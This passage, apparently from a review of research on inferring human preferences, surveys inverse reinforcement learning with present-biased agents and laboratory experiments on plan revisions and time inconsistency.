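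The unknowns have to be inferred together because each affects what the others can be. Alice's walk means she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the donut, but not so much more that she could have walked past the shop. In the example above, with everything else fixed, the café's later reward must lie between about 6 and 23. Beliefs also affect what can be inferred about preferences. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not have known, perhaps she was on her way there and settled for the café. The more confident she was that it was open, the more her walk suggests that she likes noodles.

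One person makes three trips, eating donuts on two of them and taking Beth's detour to the café on the other. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, whereas counting meals alone would suggest a preference for donuts.

The detour explains this. Somebody who prefers donuts would take it only by accident. Somebody who prefers the café but is easily tempted would take it when they could, and might well eat donuts when they couldn't (a road is closed on one of the donut trips). A probability of 0.59 means odds of only about 1.4 to 1, so the evidence is weak. It is stronger if the observer initially assumes that very erratic walkers are rare, because the detour is then harder to dismiss as an accident. When Evans and colleagues left time inconsistency out of the model, it favoured the donut shop and treated the detour as noise. Because it assumed so much noise,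 its predictions about later trips were vague.

### Agreement with human judges

Alice and Beth are invented, so they have no real preferences to check the inferences against. Evans and colleagues assumed that people are good at reading each other's preferences in familiar situations, so they asked people to interpret the same walks instead.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the café. They rated four explanations that had been common in a pilot study. They rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. But the earlier trips had already shown these judges which restaurant the walker liked, so they only had to explain a departure from it.

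In the second experiment, 31 judges wrote their own explanations for a version of Alice's walk, and 40 did so for a version of Beth's. This time, the walkers could be mistaken about which shops were open. In the judges' explanations, temptation ranked below false beliefs and simple preferences, such as liking one donut shop better than the other. The algorithm also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains these walks only if the rewards fall within a narrow range. The judges and the algorithm agreed on the top three explanations for each walk.

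In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 54% of them thought that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues compare this with the algorithm's 0.59. Their reported margin of ±7 percentage points is only one standard error for a sample of 50. A 95% interval runs from about 40% to 68%, so the result is compatible with an even split or with a majority for the donut shop. The comparison is also between a share of people and the probability that the algorithm gave to the café. If every judge had thought the café 59% likely and picked the more likely option, all of them would have picked the café.

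The experiments show that people readily explain behaviour by temptation, and that many don't equate what someone chooses most often with what they value most. This matters because an observer needs some assumptions that can't be inferred from behaviour, and the ones most people share are a natural place to start. But the judges may share a mistake. For example, they may be too quick to conclude that someone eating donuts wishes to eat vegetables, because they think people ought to eat vegetables. Evans and colleagues themselves said the field needed a better standard than human judgement.

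### Learning the bias from data

Simulated people provide a stricter test because the researcher sets their rewards and can check whether an algorithm recovers them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) used simulations to test whether an algorithm could learn how people plan without having this specified in advance.

Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that this is impossible without any assumptions, so Shah and colleagues made two. The first was that a person plans the same way in similar environments. The second was either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the environments.

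Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a probability for each move on each square. Because the network is differentiable, the algorithm can adjust either the network or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the network reproduces a person's moves. If the rewards are known for some maps, the algorithm first trains the network on those maps and then uses it to infer the rewards on the others. If no rewards are known, it starts with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner and adjusts the network and rewards together.

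The simulated people moved around random grids of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or penalty on seven squares in each grid. The six kinds of simulated people included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, each with and without softmax noise. The algorithms received 8,000 examples of behaviour. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred set of rewards by planning the best route for it and measuring the percentage of the maximum true reward that route collected. The table gives these percentages for the hyperbolic discounters.

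| Method | Naive | Sophisticated | Noisy naive | Noisy sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimal behaviour | 86.4 | 87.5 | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| Network, assuming noise but no bias | 74.4 | 77.1 | 77.3 | 74.5 |
| Network, planner learned with some known rewards | 91.1 | 91.8 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Network, planner learned with no known rewards | 87.5 | 87.9 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Exact planning, assuming no bias | 96.1 | 96.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 |

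Learning the planner helped, but for the discounters without noise it helped less than an exact calculation would have. For the naive discounter, learning the bias raised the score by about 5 points over assuming optimal behaviour, while replacing the network with an exact planner raised it by about 10, even though the exact planner ignored the bias. For an optimal person, with no bias to learn, exact planning scored 98.1% and the two learning methods scored 86.9% and 86.2% (the full table of results gives 88.5% for the second). The network only approximates the calculation of the best route, and its errors affect the rewards that an algorithm infers through it. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from these errors was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias.

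The paper's own results for noisy discounters show the opposite. The exact planner recovered less than half of the reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards recovered almost all of it. The exact planner's scores were close to those of the network that assumed optimal behaviour, so it probably failed because it made too little allowance for noise. People's choices are noisy, so learning the planner looks more promising than the paper's conclusion suggests, at least when the observer knows what people want in thousands of similar situations.

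For the naive discounter without noise, the method that predicted behaviour best was the worst at inferring rewards. This version of the algorithm, which did not start from an optimal planner, predicted 71% of moves on new maps, but its inferred rewards earned under 3% of the maximum. The version that did start from an optimal planner predicted 62% of moves and earned 87.5%, and the exact planner predicted only 25% and earned 96%. Accuracy is a harsh measure here, since several moves are often equally good, but it would still have been a poor way to choose a method for working out what the person wanted.

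### The cost of assuming the wrong bias

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used exact calculations instead of a neural network to test how much an observer gains from a correct model or loses from a wrong one. They generated 20 random environments, each with ten situations and two actions per situation. Rewards appeared in three of the situations and could take four values in each, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated the probability of each candidate by Bayes' rule.

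Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the observer gave to the true candidate. If all 64 candidates are equally likely at the start, an observer who learns nothing has a loss of ln 64, or about 4.2. A higher loss means the observer would have scored better by keeping the initial probabilities.

This happened when the observer treated a person with a systematic bias as noisily rational, meaning that they follow the softmax rule with full weight on later rewards. In a small grid world with a large reward far away and a small one nearby, a short-sighted person heads for the small reward because they don't consider the large one. An observer who assumes that they considered both concludes that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the large one, and grows more confident of this with every step the person takes.

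In many cases, the observer could avoid the problem by assuming the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength. Chan and colleagues also tested observers who assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, using a steep exponential discount and a fixed planning horizon beyond which nothing counts. An observer who assumed one when the person had the other still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

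These experiments are more relevant to impatience than to weakness of will. A steep exponential discount never reverses a plan, and a fixed horizon does so only by making the person switch to the larger, later reward when it comes into view, which is the opposite of weakness of will. Chan and colleagues also simulated hyperbolic discounting, using a formula in which a single reward r arriving after n steps is worth r/(1 + nkr). This value falls hyperbolically with delay, but it equals 1/(1/r + nk). As two rewards draw nearer, the denominator shrinks by the same amount for both, so their ranking never changes.

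In another simulation, the agents did change their minds. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, presented in 2019, describes a person with an impulsive system and a deliberate one. The impulsive system values a donut at 1 and a kale smoothie at 0, and the deliberate system values them at −1 and 1. The deliberate system makes the choice but incurs a penalty for overruling the impulsive one, equal to ψ times the value the impulsive system loses.

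If the snack is for now, the donut is worth −1 and the kale 1 − ψ, so the person picks kale only if ψ is at most 2. If the snack is for tomorrow, each system applies its own exponential discount. With a factor of 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the deliberate one, the person picks kale if ψ is at most 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Anyone with ψ between 2 and 3.3 eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow. The model combines Armstrong's two discount rates with Gul and Pesendorfer's cost of self-control.

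In a grid world with a donut and a kale smoothie, these agents eat the donut if they start close to it, and otherwise walk around it to reach the smoothie. In one of the paper's two versions, the impulsive system always expects to get the donut eventually, so resisting carries a penalty at every step near the donut and the agent keeps far away from it. In the other, the impulsive system predicts that the agent will resist, and the agent passes one square from the donut.

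In the simulation, a standard algorithm received many of these walks and the true discount rates. It assumed a rational walker, so it inferred that the person likes donuts, because nothing else could explain why someone starting near one would eat it. A helper relying on this inference would give the person a donut rather than nothing, which leaves them worse off by the deliberate system's standard. An algorithm with the correct two-system model found that only the impulsive system likes donuts. When the algorithm used the wrong version of the two-system model, the result depended on which version it used. The version in which the impulsive system foresees resistance got the preferences in the right order on the other version's walks, but the other version failed on the first version's walks, just as the rational model had.

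The correct model was also difficult to use, because methods that improved the fit step by step got stuck on poor answers and the researchers needed a much slower search. The conclusion that the donut makes the person worse off depends on the paper's assumption that the deliberate system's rewards are the person's own, which can't be confirmed from the walks.

Recognising that someone is biased does not help if the observer picks the wrong bias. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after working through the night. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might wrongly conclude that the student enjoys writing at night for its own sake. A machine acting on this conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

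*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how close a model needs to be to a person's actual behaviour. It proves that, when actions can vary continuously, the person's behaviour can differ from the observer's model by an arbitrarily small amount and still lead to a very large error in the inferred rewards. The proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the points the observer sees, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

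Their more encouraging second theorem applies if the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, both for the real person and in the observer's model. Roughly, this means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never leads them to pick vanilla. The expected squared error in the rewards is then at most a constant times the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. Hong and colleagues apply the result to people who discount too steeply. In simulations and with real people's play in a video game about landing a spacecraft, they found that small differences between the model and the person did not lead to large errors in the rewards.

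In the previous section's example, the tempted person had a β of 0.5 and valued a treat at 6 and a later benefit at 10. An observer who knows the benefit's value but guesses a β of 0.6 will wrongly value the treat at 7, but will still give the right advice, which is to wait. The advice changes only if the guess is above 0.9. However, this result depends on the observer knowing what the benefit is worth. Hong and colleagues likewise assume that the correct model would single out the true rewards, but the theorems on identification show that it often would not.

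### Biases that reveal preferences

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows the bias exactly. They had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Every bias they tried, including steep discounting, short horizons and their version of hyperbolic discounting, had this effect at some strength, except a tendency to exaggerate losses relative to gains.

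The reason is easiest to see without noise. Suppose an observer knows that a later benefit is worth 10 to someone, but not whether a treat now is worth 4 or 6. A person who gives the benefit full weight waits in both cases, so the observer learns nothing from the choice. A person with a β of 0.5 counts the benefit as 5 and takes the treat only if it is worth 6. The bias helps here because it moves the point of indifference from 10 to 5, between the two possible values of the treat. If those values were 8 and 12 instead, the observer could learn which was right from the unbiased person's choice, but not from the biased person's, who would take the treat either way.

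Random error can help too, for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person takes any treat that is better than nothing, whether it is worth 1 or 2. A person who follows the softmax rule with α = 1 takes it 73% of the time if it is worth 1 and 88% of the time if it is worth 2, so how often they mistakenly decline it shows how much they like it.

In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane with other traffic, and the observer tried to work out which of four weights the driver placed on keeping up speed. If the driver planned seven steps ahead, the car moved in much the same way for every weight. The observer's average log loss corresponds to a probability of about 25% on the true weight, no better than guessing. If the driver planned only three steps ahead, the probability rose to about 50%, because drivers who cared a great deal about speed drove badly and left the road to overtake.

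Chan and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot. But their comparison used the strength of each bias that revealed the most about the rewards, and there is no reason to think people's present bias has that strength. The observer also knew the bias exactly and had only 64 reward functions to choose from. Inferring β and the rewards together from ordinary choices is much harder.

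### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since applied the same approach to other limits on planning, and to real people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for inferring what a driver fails to pay attention to, and tests it on simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded on real roads.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their algorithm learns one reward function shared by several planners, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps, and estimates which planner best fits the person in each situation. It correctly predicted 65% of actions on the road crossing and 72% on the highway, compared with 55%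 and 63% for a standard algorithm that assumes full foresight.

The better planner hardly changed the inferred rewards. Their correlation with the standard algorithm's rewards was about 0.75 in the first task and 0.86 in the second, nearly as high as the correlation between two runs of the new algorithm (about 0.80 and 0.87). The standard algorithm may already have had the rewards roughly right, or both algorithms may have been wrong in the same way. Kim, Jeong and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no independent record of what the participants wanted. An algorithm that copied people's actions without inferring any rewards predicted those actions even better, with accuracies of 69% and 79%.

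Language models make it possible to test such methods on agents with stated priorities. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) instructed models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, such as concern for the environment or for their own payoff, and had them play three games about shared resources. They estimated the priorities from the models' moves, together with a discount factor, the chance of looking only one step ahead, and several kinds of error. Including these flaws gave better predictions than assuming optimal planning, and the inferred priorities broadly matched the instructions. The instructions are an imperfect standard, since a model may not adopt the priorities they describe.

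None of these three methods allows for preference reversals caused by delay. Abels and colleagues use an exponential discount factor, and Kim, Jeong and colleagues assume that how far ahead people look depends on their situation. Evans and colleagues' algorithm does allow for reversals, but it has not yet been tested in a comparable way on real people whose preferences are known.

An observer can also infer rewards without modelling the bias. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require only an upper limit on how much reward each person loses by not behaving optimally. Their method keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit. Adding people can only shrink this set. If the people vary enough, the set can come close to the set of rewards under which the best behaviour is optimal, even if nobody behaves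 optimally.

If someone takes a treat now over a later benefit worth 10, and an observer assumes they lose at most 5 by doing so, the treat could be worth 6, in which case they lose 4, or 11, in which case they lose nothing. If a second person with the same values waits for the benefit and loses at most half a unit by waiting, the treat can't be worth 11. These limits are hard to set, because to say how much a smoker loses by smoking, an observer would already need a good idea of how much the smoker values cigarettes and health.

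## Laboratory experiments on plans and later choices

In a laboratory, researchers can record what people plan to do and then see what they do when the time comes. Most experiments on present bias have used sums of money paid on different dates. A participant chooses between $100 today and various larger sums in a week, and the researcher records the smallest sum for which they will wait. The researcher then offers the same kind of choice between $100 in four weeks and larger sums in five. Suppose someone needs $108 to wait a week starting today, but only $103 to wait from week four to week five. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, their β is 103/108, or about 0.95, if each extra dollar is worth the same to them.

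This person gave both answers on the same day, so they have not broken a plan. The answers only suggest that they will want $108 in week four. In a revision experiment, researchers check this by asking them again then. Participants usually know that a random draw will decide whether their plan or their later choice takes effect, so they have a reason to take both seriously.

### Snacks, work and money

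In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen published one of the best-known experiments on whether people revise earlier choices. Participants chose a snack to receive in a week, and a week later the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again. *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026), a paper on what such revisions can prove, uses the experiment as a leading example. Strack and Taubinsky report that about half the participants chose a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20% did so on the day.

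In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) studied how people plan work. According to their 2013 working paper, they recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, for seven weeks of tedious computer tasks, transcribing blurred Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris. Anyone who finished everything received $100 at the end, so participants were deciding only when to work. In week one, they divided tasks between weeks two and three. Each task they put off added between half a task and one and a half tasks to week three, depending on the rate. In week two, they divided the same work again without seeing their first answers.

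The 80 participants in the main analysis planned to do an average of 26.6 tasks in week two, but cut this to 24.1 when the week arrived. To estimate β from these cuts, Augenblick and colleagues also needed to know how quickly the work becomes more unpleasant as it piles up. They estimated this from people's responses to the different rates, and put β at 0.89. By their estimates, someone who planned to split 50 tasks equally would do only 21 or 22 of them in week two.

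Most of the same people also divided $20 between dates several weeks apart. Their β for money was 0.97, or 0.99 in the choices with a three-week delay, which was too close to 1 to count as evidence of any bias. People's estimated β for money was almost unrelated to their β for work (correlation −0.05). Measuring someone's present bias with money could therefore mispredict how likely they were to put off a tedious job.

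Before a second round of the experiment, participants could choose to raise the probability that their advance plan would count from 10% to 90%. When this commitment was free, 59% chose it. They had cut their planned work by an average of 3.6 tasks in the first round, compared with 0.9 for the others. When the commitment meant giving up 25 cents, about nine in ten participants turned it down. This suggests that many people who revised their plans saw the revisions as a problem but weren't willing to pay much to prevent them.

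Each answer in this experiment had at most a 9% chance of taking effect, which may have weakened the temptation. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) asked workers to split 30 to 50 minutes of tasks across two weeks and found far greater present bias when a choice's consequence was certain as well as immediate.

Halevy (2015) objects in *Time Consistency* that the Berkeley participants made their plans in a laboratory but revised them online, so the change of setting may have affected their answers. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* by having 115 people complete three days of transcription work entirely online. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day, which implies a β of between 0.70 and 0.79. For money, the estimates of β ranged from 0.95 to 1.09 and were not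 significantly different from 1.

Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies and found the same difference. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.94 for money (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for other rewards (0.64 to 0.86). Present bias for work was stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume. With a β of 0.75, someone would take 8 now over 10 later, but with a β of 0.94 they would wait.

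Present bias is weak for money. This is what we would expect from Ramsey's argument about borrowing and lending, since receiving $100 today does not mean enjoying it today. Augenblick and colleagues also note that this bias almost disappears on average when researchers make later payments as reliable and easy to collect as immediate ones.

### Inconsistency without present bias

The models with shifting weights assume that a person's weights depend only on delay, so that someone deciding in March weighs "now" against "next week" just as they did in February. If this is true, a researcher can detect future reversals from answers given on a single day. Halevy tested the assumption with 117 first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. Each student gave three answers:

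- **Today's price**: the smallest sum for which they would give up $100 today and wait a week.
- **The planned price**: the smallest sum, stated today, for which they would wait from week four to week five.
- **The later price**: the smallest sum, stated in week four, for which they would wait from week four to week five.

A student's preferences are stationary if today's price equals the planned price, time invariant if today's price equals the later price, and time consistent if the planned price equals the later price. Any two of these equalities imply the third.

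Suppose a student asks for $103 today and plans to ask for $103 in week four, but asks for $107 when week four comes. The first two answers show no present bias, yet the student has broken the plan. Something made the student more impatient in the meantime, perhaps an unexpected bill.

Halevy repeated the experiment with 59 other students, who waited five weeks and did not know they would face the same choices again. He wanted to check that the first group had not simply repeated their answers to avoid the risk from the random draw. The table shows how many students fitted each pattern.

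| Pattern | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All three properties | 41 | 22 |
| Time consistent only | 15 | 3 |
| Stationary only | 25 | 12 |
| Time invariant only | 12 | 6 |
| None of the three | 24 | 16 |

On these figures, 48% of the first group and 42% of the second were time consistent. The sums rose in steps of $1, so a student who was indifferent between two options might move by a step without really changing their mind. If we count one-step differences as consistent, the shares rise to 60% and 56%.

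Halevy concludes that about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. This is true of the first group if we ignore one-step differences (24 of 47), but the share is 41% if we count them, and between 35% and 38% in the second group. The stronger evidence against present bias as the main cause is that only 8 of the 95 inconsistent students in the two experiments fitted the textbook account exactly, meaning that they were time invariant and more impatient about today than about week four.

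The students may not have changed their minds at random. In the first experiment, 37 of the 61 inconsistent students moved towards the immediate payment, though this is not significantly more than half. Of those 37, 18 had refused to wait a week even for $110 in at least one of the lists with an immediate payment, which Halevy takes as a sign that they were short of cash. Someone who needs rent money this week has a good reason to revise a plan, and an observer would be wrong to blame the revision on weak will.

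These students were choosing between sums of money, for which present bias is small, so the results may not carry over to snacks or work. But they show that people's answers on a single day are a poor substitute for asking them again later. The 15 students in the first group who were only time consistent did not change their minds, although their answers on the first day suggested they would.

### Errors that look like impatience

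Some people may look impatient because they find it hard to work out what a delayed payment is worth to them. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by also asking people to value immediate payments that required the same arithmetic. For example, people valued "$50 in 12 months" and "$50 shrunk 12 times", an immediate payment of $50 reduced by 4% twelve times. The second question has a right answer, about $30.60, and anyone who gives a different one can lose money.

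Enke and colleagues gave 500 people 18 questions of each kind, in random order. They compared people on whichever kind came first, so that answers to one kind couldn't influence answers to the other. For the questions with real delays, answers followed the familiar hyperbolic pattern, with the implied annual rate of impatience falling by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. For the shrinking payments, it fell by 4.8 points for each extra 12 steps, 86% as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to the shrinking payments, they got a β of 0.85, although nobody had to wait for anything.

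The pattern arises because people's answers respond too little to the number of steps. After one step, a payment is worth 96% of the original, and after 84 steps about 3%. Suppose someone who is unsure of the sums says 85% and 30%. Their answers imply a loss of 15% in the first step, but an average loss of only 1.4% per step over all 84. They seem very impatient at first and very patient later, even though they are trying to apply a constant rate.

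Answers to questions about real delays showed signs of the same problem. Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people some questions twice, and also asked how sure they were of their answers. When people expressed no doubt and gave the same answer both times, impatience declined only about a tenth as strongly as in the other answers. Doubt also went with more hyperbolic answers among 500 people who chose between food-delivery vouchers they had a chance of receiving. When the researchers wrote the sums or dates as puzzles, such as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12" for $40, and allowed 25 seconds for each decision, answers became even more hyperbolic.

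The comparison with shrinking payments is weakened because the delayed payments were hypothetical and the shrinking ones were real. But the vouchers were real too, and the tests agree, so most of the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money seems likely to come from errors of this kind. This matters for any observer who estimates β from the shape of a discount curve, as many studies have done.

Errors of this kind do not explain all the evidence for present bias. Enke and colleagues also moved both payments four or six months into the future without changing the interval between them. People became slightly more patient, by about 3 to 4 percentage points a year, as present bias predicts. In the version with shrinking payments, the equivalent change made them slightly less patient. Difficulty with long intervals cannot account for a change when the interval stays the same, so a small present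 bias over money seems to be real. Arithmetic errors probably do not explain the results on work either, because the Berkeley participants divided the same tasks between the same two dates both times.

### Patient people with poor forecasts or risky rewards

Hyperbolic discounting can also come from people who reason correctly and care equally about the present and the future. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, assume that people have to imagine what future rewards will be like, and that their impressions are less reliable for rewards further away. The argument goes as follows:

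1. A reward has a true value u. The person's impression of it equals u plus a random error, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, as v × t.
2. The person knows from experience that rewards of this kind vary around an average of 0, with a variance of w.
3. The best estimate combines the impression with this experience. It multiplies the impression by w/(w + vt), which equals 1/(1 + kt), where k = v/w.

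The person puts less trust in impressions of more distant rewards. Impressions are correct on average, so the average estimate of a reward worth u is u/(1 + kt). This is the hyperbolic discount function, even though the person does not discount future rewards at all.

Suppose k is 1 per day, and someone can have a reward worth 6 on Friday or one worth 10 on Saturday. Five days earlier, on Sunday, their average estimates are 6/6 = 1 for the Friday reward and 10/7, or about 1.4, for the Saturday reward, so they usually plan to wait. On Friday, they can see clearly that the nearer reward is worth 6, while their average estimate of the later one is 10/2 = 5, so they usually take the 6. An observer who knew the true values could predict this reversal. But the person would not want to prevent it, because they expect to be better informed on Friday than on Sunday.

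Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving lowers the driver's utility by 2, and hitting the pothole will lower it by 4. Most potholes are small, with an average loss of 1, and the driver sees this one so poorly that the error in the perceived loss has nine times the variance of losses across potholes. The best estimate of the loss is therefore 1 + (4 − 1)/10 = 1.3. The driver keeps going because this is less than the loss from swerving, not because of a lack of self-control.

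The theory predicts that people will seem more patient when they can forecast better, and some evidence supports this. Gabaix and Laibson describe an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people given an extra hour to think before dividing up some work had a measured discount rate 16 percentage points lower. Monkeys seem to discount rewards by about 10% per second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all when the same choice resembles foraging for food.

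Imperfect foresight explains reversals about unfamiliar things better than reversals about familiar ones, such as smoking a daily cigarette. Someone choosing a familiar chocolate bar is less likely to have much left to learn about it. A person who keeps reversing in the same direction should also come to expect it and correct their estimates. The Berkeley participants who had revised their plans most were the most likely to accept a free commitment, whereas people who expected to be better informed later would want to keep their options open.

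Risk can produce the same curve. In 1998, the biologist Peter Sozou considered someone who may lose a promised reward before it arrives but does not know how high the risk is. If the reward disappears at a constant rate λ, it survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting. But the person has to average over all the values that λ might have. Suppose they think low rates more likely than high ones, with a probability density of (1/k)e^(−λ/k), so that the average rate is k. The chance that the reward survives is then

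∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kt), where λ runs from zero to infinity.

The curve flattens because a reward that has lasted a long time is probably safe. For the same reason, the person need not break their plans. With k = 1 per week, they take 10 now over 15 in a week, because the 15 has only an even chance of surviving. If the dates are four and five weeks away, they would rather wait for the 15, which is worth 15/6 = 2.5, than take the 10, which is worth 10/5 = 2. If four weeks pass and both rewards are still on offer, the average rate of loss they expect has fallen from 1 to 0.2 per week. The 15 is now worth 15/1.2 = 12.5, so they still wait.

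In Halevy's terms, such a person is time consistent without being stationary. Halevy suggests that some students may not have trusted the experimenter until a payment had proved reliable. Of the 15 students in the first experiment who were only time consistent, 8 were more impatient when the choice involved today, as this explanation requires. The other 7 may have worried that they would miss more classes towards the end of term.

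Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger which suggests that certainty matters in itself. People preferred an early payment that was certain to a later one that had an 80% chance of arriving. When the early payment had a 50% chance and the later one a 40% chance, they became more patient, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the earlier one. Immediate rewards are usually certain and future ones seldom are, so in experiments a preference for certainty can easily be mistaken for a preference for the present.

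### When a revision shows inconsistency

People can also revise a plan because they have learned something. Suppose that someone who walks to work has to say on Sunday whether they will take an umbrella on Monday. Getting soaked is much worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing, so they plan to take it. On Monday they look out of the window, and four times out of five it is dry, so they leave the umbrella at home. Over a year, an observer would see them abandon the prudent plan for the comfortable option most weeks and never do the reverse, even though their preferences were consistent throughout.

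Strack and Taubinsky show that the snack experiment's results could have the same explanation. In one example, people like the unhealthy snack better by 1 unit on 80% of days, and on the other 20% they feel so full that they like the healthy one better by 5. Someone who does not know which kind of day to expect should choose the healthy snack in advance, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. If 38% of people do not know how they will feel and the rest do, about 50% choose the healthy snack in advance and 20% on the day. All the switches are towards the unhealthy snack, even though nobody has present bias.

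Their main theorem concerns options that lie along a scale, such as the number of tasks to do this week. It assumes that each person has a favourite point on the scale and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. This is always true when there are only two options. Suppose an observer knows how someone ranked all the options in advance and exactly how often they hold each ranking later. The observer can conclude that the person is time-inconsistent, rather than time-consistent with changing tastes or information, only if the person preferred one option to another in advance but always prefers the other later.

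Choices show how often someone prefers an option but not how strongly. If people still choose the healthy snack one day in five, an observer can suppose that they care a great deal about it on those days. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision experiment in which people always reversed their ranking of some pair of options, so none of these experiments proves time inconsistency without further assumptions.

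Estimates of β depend heavily on those assumptions. In a simplified version of the work experiment, people plan to do half of the work at the earlier date but do an average of 45% when it arrives. With one fixed formula for how unpleasant the work is, this implies a β of 0.82 if people learn at the earlier date how hard the work will be on both dates, and the difficulty on one date is unrelated to the difficulty on the other. Under other assumptions about what people learn and when, the same data imply a β as low as 0.56 or as high as 1.53. For the actual Berkeley data, Strack and Taubinsky find that any β between 0.66 and 1.12 is possible, even after they drop the most extreme 20% of individual estimates.

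These results make some possibilities more likely than others. Varying tastes can make someone's usual choice differ from their plan only if they want the planned option rarely but strongly, as with the umbrella. If their tastes varied evenly around the average, they would choose the planned option at least half the time. It would be a coincidence if snacks and transcription tasks both had this lopsided pattern. But hunger does change what people want to eat, as Read and van Leeuwen found, and an observer can't rule out the lopsided pattern just by counting choices.

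Strack and Taubinsky's remedy is to measure in money how strongly people prefer one option to another. The researcher asks people, both in advance and on the day, how much they would pay for the snack they prefer, with payment due some time later. For a time-consistent person, the price they give in advance must equal the average price they give on the day. Suppose someone would pay $1 in advance to have the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. The healthy snack is then worth an average of only 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to them on the day, so changing hunger alone can't explain the revision.

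This works only if the money is worth the same to the person on both occasions. That is plausible for small sums that arrive later, since being hungry on Tuesday hardly affects what a dollar is worth next month. It is much less plausible for people like Halevy's students who needed cash in week four.

Experiments that pay people by the task can use the same method. Someone with a β of 0.75 who is paid later should, on average, want a third more money to do a task today than they wanted when they planned it. Cerrone and colleagues applied this by asking participants how much they would work at five different wages. Their β of 0.70 to 0.79 is therefore harder to explain by new information than the estimates from earlier revision experiments.

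The method assumes that people have accurate expectations, so it cannot by itself separate present bias from optimism about how easy the work will be. In another experiment on work, Gibson and co-authors gave people information about their own past choices. They concluded that present bias was not the only cause of people's inconsistent choices and that optimism fitted the results. In the experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, however, participants chose 14% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and they had predicted a drop of 10%. Optimism cannot easily explain that prediction, because people who merely underestimated the work would not have foreseen the drop.

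### Correcting, respecting or resisting a revision

An adviser needs to know why someone revised a plan, because the right response depends on the cause. If the person misjudged the effect of a delay, the adviser should calculate that effect and ask them to choose again. Neither the plan nor the later choice deserves priority, since the person may have made the same mistake in both. The adviser could simply give the right answer when the experiment uses shrinking payments, but with real delays the answer depends on how much the person cares about the future. Even then, it would help to show in plain figures what each option leads to.

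A person with poor foresight needs information early. The driver would have wanted to know that the pothole was deep, but would gain nothing from a device that stopped them changing course. Someone who takes a smaller reward because the larger one may never arrive is right to discount the larger one, and an adviser who gave future rewards full weight would be ignoring a real risk. Guaranteeing the larger reward would be more useful.

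Holding people to their plans harms them when their tastes have changed. In the snack example, someone who always had to eat the healthy snack they had planned would lose 1 unit on 80% of days and gain nothing on the others, when they would have chosen it anyway. The tempted person from the earlier sections also asks for a treat after planning to do without it. This person values the treat at 6 and a later benefit at 10, and has a β of 0.5. If the benefit deserves its full weight, holding them to the plan gains them 4 units each time.

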